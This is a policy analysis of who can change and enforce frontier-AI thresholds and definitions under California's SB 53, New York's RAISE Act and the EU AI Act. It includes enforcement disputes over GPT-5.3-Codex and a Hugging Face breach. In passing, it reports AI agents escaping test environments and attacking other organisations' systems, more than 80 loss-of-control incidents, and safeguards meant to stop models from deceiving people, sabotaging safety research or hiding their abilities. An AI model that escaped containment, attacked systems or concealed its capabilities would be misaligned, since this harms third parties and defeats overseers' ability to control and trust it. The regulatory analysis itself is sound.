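A company can change its own safety policy whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in the week it launched GPT-4.1. It can only lobby for changes to a statute, and who has the power to make those changes depends on the law and on the definition.

| What someone wants to change | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation from a state department | Legislature | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
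| Revenue threshold | Legislature, after the same recommendation | Legislature | No such threshold |
| Status of distilled and fine-tuned models | Legislature, after the same recommendation | Legislature, and perhaps the financial regulator by rule | Commission, through non-binding guidelines |
| Meaning of deployment or placing on the market | Legislature, with no required review | Legislature, though the regulator could clarify the wording | Parliament and the Council, though the Commission can revise its own reading |

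### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether three of the law's definitions need changing and, if so, how. They are the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself because, as the law blog Regulatory Oversight points out, the legislature must approve and adopt any update. The review provision doesn't require the legislature to vote on one.

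The California Department of Technology reproduces the five factors it must take into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the definitions will cover them. Earlier is better.
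4. How complicated it is to work out who and what is covered. Simpler is better.
5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

A compute threshold does well on the third and fourth factors but badly on the fifth. The department could suggest that developers publish their compute figures, but that falls outside the review because it would create a new duty rather than change a definition.

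The first factor gives the federal government some influence over California's law. If Congress adopted a higher threshold, the department would have to recommend matching it unless that would defeat the purposes of SB 53. The department only has to consider federal guidance.

The three definitions that must be reviewed regularly do not include "deploy", "foundation model" or "critical safety incident". The legislature can amend these other definitions at any time, but no one has to check regularly whether they still work. The required review therefore does not cover the primary-purpose exception to "deploy", which gives developers the most room to treat a release as a test.

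The department took submissions through a web form until the end of May 2026, with a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional comments. It told contributors that it might publish their responses under their names, but it does not seem to have done so yet. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed.

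An article in Lawfare suggests counting all the compute used to train a fine-tuned model, including the original developer's, but limiting which companies qualify as frontier developers. If the law left out the original developer's compute, application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. But counting it without that limit might make Airbnb a frontier developer for fine-tuning Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, for customer service.

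SB 53 may already exclude Airbnb, because Airbnb itself would not have used enough compute, but the review would be a good place to settle this. The article also says the department can update the definition, but the department can only recommend changes.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". If that is right, the first yearly review matters more than later ones, because companies build their compliance programmes around the first settled definition and other states copy it.

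### How California's officials lost the power to adjust the scope

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more control by creating a Board of Frontier Models that could update by regulation which models the law covered. But the bill also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing power, and only the legislature could have changed that figure, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

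Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a later California State Assembly analysis). He then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A draft of the report called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification" (quoted in *From veto to victory*, by the law firm BCLP).

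SB 53 at first followed that advice by letting the attorney general adjust its scope. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told the California Legislature that the experts had recommended this. Lawmakers later replaced that power with the department's yearly report, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it in September 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

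Newsom therefore vetoed a bill whose definitions officials could have updated and signed one whose definitions only the legislature can change. There is a reasonable case for leaving changes to the legislature. An attorney general who sets the scope of a law also decides whom he can sue under it, and companies might prefer that elected lawmakers decide who is covered, since coverage can expose them to penalties of $1 million per violation.

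The drawback of changing the threshold through legislation is delay, because California laws passed in a regular session normally take effect on the following 1 January. If lawmakers acted on the first report during 2027, a new threshold would probably apply from January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed the original law.

### The governor's proposals of November 2026

Lawmakers may reopen SB 53 sooner for other reasons. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) reported that he wanted incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". That change would remove much of the doubt about whether a developer must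 report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. It proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes. The recommendations are not binding. They need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency.

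Press accounts of these proposals focus on the new duties and give little detail about who would have them. Random Lengths News refers to standards for all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the legislature adds the duties but keeps SB 53's definitions, the same 10^26 threshold will determine whether the state can inspect a model during training or order a company to shut it down. A developer just above the threshold would then gain far more from a narrow reading of the definitions than it does now, when a small developer mainly avoids a seven-item report. But disputes over the date of deployment would matter less if a duty applied from the start of training.

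Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

Voters could also adopt a definition through a ballot measure. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed measure that would create a state AI safety commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". The measure defines these companies by the scale of a company and its AI research in California. The state legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law allows it, so a definition adopted this way could be harder to update than SB 53's.

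### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. According to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, she reportedly threatened either to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or to veto it. She and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text.

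The compromise took the form of a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill as the legislature passed it and the legislature passes a second bill with the changes they have agreed. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the second in March 2026. Her first signature was legally unconditional, since the original act would have taken effect even if the legislature had not passed the second bill. But her power to veto the act gave her leverage over the definitions.

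In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The objection is fair to some of the wording, such as the ban on releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It is a less convincing reason for changing the triggers, because the original bill was more specific about distilled models and internal use than the act that replaced it.

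When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote in a memo that developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major incidents. Lawmakers removed the audits and whistleblower protections before the bill reached the governor. Bores's office believed that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. The rewrite kept the safety plan and the incident reports.

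MultiState judged that both versions "successfully cover the most advanced developers of AI models". That is probably true of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which easily meet either test. The rewrite matters more for well-funded companies with little revenue and for models that developers distil from larger ones.

The main practical benefit for the industry was uniformity. By the time New York's law takes effect, frontier developers will have spent a year complying with almost the same definitions in California.

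### What New York's regulator can do

The amended act lets the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement it "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with SB 53, which gives no broad rulemaking power to the agency that oversees it.

This power probably doesn't extend to the numerical thresholds. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that a regulatory definition can clarify or interpret a statutory one but generally can't eliminate or override it. The paper discusses federal agencies, but the principle should also hold for New York's agencies. A rule that lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations or raised the revenue test to $1 billion would contradict the act.

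The department has more freedom where the act is vague. It could specify what evidence shows that the "primary purpose" of giving someone access is evaluation, or how much control makes an investor an affiliate. It could also clarify whether computing "for" reinforcement learning includes generating a model's attempts. Each of these rules could bring more or fewer models and companies within the act.

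A rule that counted a teacher model's compute towards its student's total would be riskier, because the legislature deleted the clause on distilled models and a regulator probably can't restore it.

The act also allows the department to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could therefore ask companies that are already covered to report on their distilled models, which would produce some of the same information without changing the definition of a frontier model.

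From January 2028, New York's department must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and include any updates to the act that it recommends. This is broader than California's review, which is limited to three definitions, so the department could recommend changing "deploy". But it is less demanding, because the department doesn't have to assess any particular definition.

### Delegated acts and guidelines in the EU

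The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it must adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 March 2027, the threshold could apply in June, or in September after an extension.

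Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper compute lets more companies cross a fixed threshold. The article has no rule for choosing between them, although the phrase "the state of the art" suggests raising the threshold as the leading models use more compute.

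The Commission has not changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and there is no public sign that it has proposed a delegated act to do so. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, also left the threshold in place. An outdated threshold causes fewer problems in the EU than in the two states, because providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

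The Commission can revise its guidelines even more easily, because neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve them. The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, the one-third rule for modified models and the 30% margin for compute estimates exist only in the guidelines, so a developer that wants more lenient treatment of fine-tuning has to persuade only the Commission.

A delegated act under Article 51(3) can't alter the definitions of "provider" or "placing on the market". Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act itself, as they did for other provisions through the Omnibus.

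### Copies and federal pre-emption

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois now defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as California, but goes further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it unanimously. OpenAI endorsed the bill and said the three states were "beginning to create a de facto national framework".

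A definition is harder to change once other states have copied it. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, Illinois and New York would keep theirs unless they passed amendments. A developer whose training compute fell between the two thresholds would have duties only in California, and could argue there that the state had departed from a national consensus. If California raised its threshold, the developers it exempted would still have duties in the other two states, so the change would make little difference to them.

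Congress could pass a federal law that pre-empts, or displaces, the laws of all three states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation. It was still a discussion draft in late August 2026. By then one of its backers, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

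Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that would permanently pre-empt the states. An Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce it, and Mowshowitz warns that nobody else could if that official chose not to. He had not yet read the whole bill. He also mentions an early analysis that found the regulator could move the thresholds, but its author relied on an AI model to produce it, so the finding needs checking against the bill.

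A narrow federal definition combined with broad pre-emption would narrow the state laws more than any rewrite so far. Suppose Congress regulated only models trained with more than 10^27 operations but barred states from regulating the development of any AI model. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which all three states now cover, would then have no frontier duties anywhere in the United States. The scope of the pre-emption clause therefore matters as much as the definition of a frontier model.

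Proposals tend to be more precise about pre-emption than about definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that one frontier developer's blueprint for federal law specified pre-emption far more fully than the definitions of its thresholds.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws in New York and California prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court. According to Mondaq, a later order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. California's Department of Technology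 might have to consider that decision as federal guidance but probably wouldn't have to align with it.

In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, but he objected to the administration's attempt to stop states from acting when Congress has not (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply. That weakness would matter more if states could no longer add audit requirements, as Illinois has.

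### Should the threshold go up or down?

Critics of the fixed threshold disagree about what is wrong with it. The Center for Data Innovation worries that it will cover too many models and turn exceptional rules into ordinary ones. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this "scope creep" and sees the yearly review as a safeguard against it.

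The opposite worry is that efficiency gains will let dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, though its publisher, the libertarian Reason Foundation, generally approves of the law's limited scope. The Carnegie Endowment points to DeepSeek's models, which were below 10^26 operations in 2025 but appeared far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Those results show weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, but weak safeguards matter more as abilities grow.

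Both trends can be true at once, but they support changing the threshold in opposite directions. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations. The second column lowers it at Reason's rate to keep it at the same level of capability. The third multiplies it by 4.6 each year, Epoch's figure for the growth of the largest training runs.

| Time from now | Same capability | Same position relative to the largest runs |
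|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| 32 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^27 |
| 48 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^28 |

After 16 months the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 15, and after four years by a factor of more than 3,000, so no compromise between them would serve both aims for long. Reason's estimated rate of efficiency gains is slower than the others discussed earlier, so the real gap could be wider.

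Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the threshold should rise to track the leading companies or fall to track a fixed level of danger. Raising it would be easier to justify if defences had improved, for example if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, as well as developers with fewer resources.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI consult companies, develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. This could exclude weak models that took a lot of compute and include strong ones that took little. But the Center also wants the category to stay small, and praises the EU for comparing models with the most advanced ones. These aims conflict if a hundred models become able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A definition based on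 that ability would cover all hundred. One based on rank would cover only the best few, and companies could again argue that a model is "not a frontier model" because a better one exists.

California's expert report favoured using several factors, including capabilities and the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. LawAI, commenting on a draft, agreed that thresholds need updating but was less concerned that they are arbitrary. It observed that risk rarely jumps at a particular number in any field, and governments set thresholds anyway.

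Legislatures could also set different thresholds for different duties. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below 10^26 operations. Requiring those reports would cover efficient models from companies that are already frontier developers, with little added burden on anyone else. It would not cover companies whose models have all stayed below the threshold. To include them, California would need a lower threshold for incident reports, which it could adopt while raising the one for safety frameworks.

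## Terms left to developers, and who can overrule a narrow reading

Only legislatures and regulators can change the statutory triggers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act let large frontier developers define several related terms in their safety frameworks, which they write, publish and can amend. The attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its framework, so the developer's own wording becomes part of its legal duties.

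### What the framework decides

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, but it does not define the phrase. A large developer's framework must describe how the company determines when its models are modified enough to need a report.

Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and again in early June 2025. Under SB 53, which was not yet in force, Google might not have owed a report for either update if its framework treated a modification as substantial only when it moved the model to a higher risk level. If the framework treated any clear gain in coding ability as substantial, Google might have owed two reports. SB 53 does not rule out either approach.

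This freedom has some limit, because the duty to report comes from the statute and the framework only describes how the company applies it. If a framework counted only a new pre-training run as a substantial modification, a court could reject that method. A new pre-training run produces a new model, so under that reading the statute's words about modified versions would have no purpose. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they do not need a framework, so they may never publish a method.

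Developers also choose their own capability thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, but each large developer decides which abilities suggest that a model could pose one. One company might set its biological threshold at helping an amateur, and another at helping a trained biologist. The same model could then need extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so critics can compare them with those standards, but this requirement does not set a minimum.

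The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. A developer could measure this by the share of its staff who use the model. Use by thirty researchers running thousands of AI agents might then never count as extensive, although many experts worry most about models being used for AI research. A measure based on computing power or the number of agents would cover this use.

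A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change. The deadline seems to run from the change itself, so a developer could relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the developer had to comply with its published framework, which until 31 March was the old one. SB 53 does not clearly settle which version applies between the change and its publication.

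The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same wording on all these points, except that it requires a framework to describe each item "in detail". This requirement gives New York a better argument against a framework that merely repeats the statute.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also write a framework and set their own risk levels, but the Code gives them less freedom than the state laws do.

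| Question | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When does a changed model need a new or updated report? | When it is "substantially modified", by a method the developer describes | When changes materially undermine the developer's case for accepting the model's risks |
| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer | The developer, but the thresholds must be measurable |
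| Which risks must the developer assess? | Those that fit the statutory definition of catastrophic risk | Four named risks, and any others the developer identifies |
| Who learns of a change to the framework, and when? | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |

The Code's four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but a signatory cannot drop harmful manipulation from its assessments under the Code. Whether a signatory must update a report also depends on the risk rather than on how much it changed the model. The Code's main disadvantage is that the full reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders have less chance to challenge them.

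### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The main public test of a developer's own wording came about a month after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

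OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI broke both its own policy and SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy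 evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked it, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

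The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of mid-November 2026, there is no public sign that it has acted on the allegation.

Nobody in this dispute denied that GPT-5.3-Codex was a covered model or that OpenAI had deployed it. OpenAI narrowed a trigger in its own framework by reading a second condition into it. The condition has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to act on a hidden aim. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when it already had the test results, and a company that can clarify its rules at that point can choose a reading under which its model passes.

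SB 53's good-faith defence covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it sincerely believed its own reading. The court could consider that belief when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The defence would be more useful for OpenAI's public claim that it had complied.

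If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish the amended version with a justification. OpenAI would presumably say that it had explained the framework without changing it.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt the plan it wants and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Enforcing such plans may lead companies to write vaguer ones, since a specific promise is easier to break.

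### What California's attorney general can do

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a company released a model without a transparency report, a court might find one violation or one for each day the report was late. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which by definition was above $500 million. A company could therefore treat the penalty as a small cost, although it would also have to weigh the publicity and the risk of further violations.

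The attorney general does not have to accept a company's or another agency's reading of the law. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, but a court could disagree.

Employees can alert the attorney general to a narrow reading that outsiders would not see. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act by the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training chips may not be one, but SB 53 preserves other staff's protection under California's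 general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can also demand information directly. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models.

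On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled by mid-November.

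Under these older laws, the state can avoid most of the disputed definitions. It does not have to prove that a model exceeded 10^26 operations, that OpenAI had deployed it or that the breach was a critical safety incident. SB 53 leaves this option open because its duties add to those under other laws. The attorney general could still argue under the unfair competition law that OpenAI broke SB 53, since that law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

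The penalties differ too. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher, because California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more than the penalties.

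There seems to be no public record of an action to collect penalties under SB 53. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, so the coalition could not recover them even if it won.

### New York's two enforcers

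From January 2027, New York's attorney general can sue large frontier developers over the same four kinds of failure, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's act does not let private parties sue over violations and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The Department of Financial Services has less power to punish developers but more power to interpret the law. The daily $1,000 charge for a missing disclosure statement also applies when a large developer leaves false information uncorrected. A company that wrongly considered itself exempt for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The department's rules could specify what counts as a substantial modification or as extensive internal use.

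The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, so outsiders will be able to see which companies are missing. Competitors will have a reason to complain, because large developers fund the office in proportional shares, and a company that interprets the act as not covering it raises what the others pay.

New York also makes it harder for a developer to delay an incident report by putting off deciding whether an incident occurred. The 72-hour reporting period can start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if it has not yet reached that conclusion.

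### The AI Office and the European courts

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers than the authorities in either state. Since August 2026, it has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market.

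The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, including start-ups that would face no penalty under SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the main duties, giving incorrect or misleading information, or refusing access to a model.

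The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a careful legal opinion behind its narrow reading might therefore avoid a fine the first time, but it would have trouble using the same defence after the Commission had rejected that reading. It could also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

There is no public sign so far that the Commission has fined a provider under these rules.

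### How an authority could learn a model's training compute

A regulator can't overrule a company's claim to be below a compute threshold without evidence of how much compute the company used. The EU has the most direct way to get that evidence. Providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute in their technical documentation and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. This duty also applies below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The AI Office can therefore check a provider's claim that its model is just under the threshold, and can fine the provider for supplying a false figure.

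Evaluating a model is less useful for this purpose because a strong result might come from efficient training instead of a large amount of compute. This limitation matters less in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities.

SB 53 does not require developers to report or publish their training compute, even for models above the threshold. The attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation, and the records could be ambiguous. Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its invoices show that the run used 80 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At peak speed, the chips could have performed:

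80 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations a second ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations

The developer's claim is true if the chips averaged 28% of their peak speed, but the model is over California's threshold if they averaged more than about 35%. The invoices can't show which average is correct, and they may also include failed experiments that did not contribute to the model.

Training logs and the model's configuration would be better evidence. If they show 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The chips must then have averaged about 42% of their peak speed, and the developer's figure is wrong. The state and the developer could still disagree about which operations count, but the state would know what training the developer had done.

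To get this far, the attorney general needs a reason to investigate and staff who can understand the records. Bonta's office is building its own AI expertise through an oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report of his interview with Reuters.

New York's attorney general can also subpoena business records when investigating repeated illegality. The Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to collect the figures routinely. It could ask large developers to state the compute of every model they release, including those they consider exempt. A company that denied being a frontier developer would probably argue that the department had no power to ask.

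### Can disclosure work without verification?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 makes enforcement depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published its framework, its risk classification and a safety report. If OpenAI had instead classified the model as lower risk, outsiders would have had much less evidence.

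Defenders of the law can reply that mandatory disclosure makes false statements risky. A company that misdescribed its safety work under the voluntary commitments faced mainly criticism, but a large developer that misleads the public can face a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general can compare each published document with internal records. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill presents transparency as the means of holding developers accountable.

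The November lawsuit shows how this could work, although it relies on other laws. According to the complaint described by Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. These are allegations, and the gap does not prove that any public statement was false, but investigators obtained information that the public did not have. The state also complains that OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

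Liability for false statements works poorly against a company that decides the law does not cover it. If a developer privately concludes that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations, it does not have to publish anything or tell the state how it reached that figure, so it makes no statement that could be false. The reply is therefore more convincing about how covered companies manage risk than about which companies and models are covered.

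Independent checks could help with both. *Trust but Verify* supports SB 53's approach but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. In 2026 the state's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that would require California to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Testers might still depend on the companies they examine. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.
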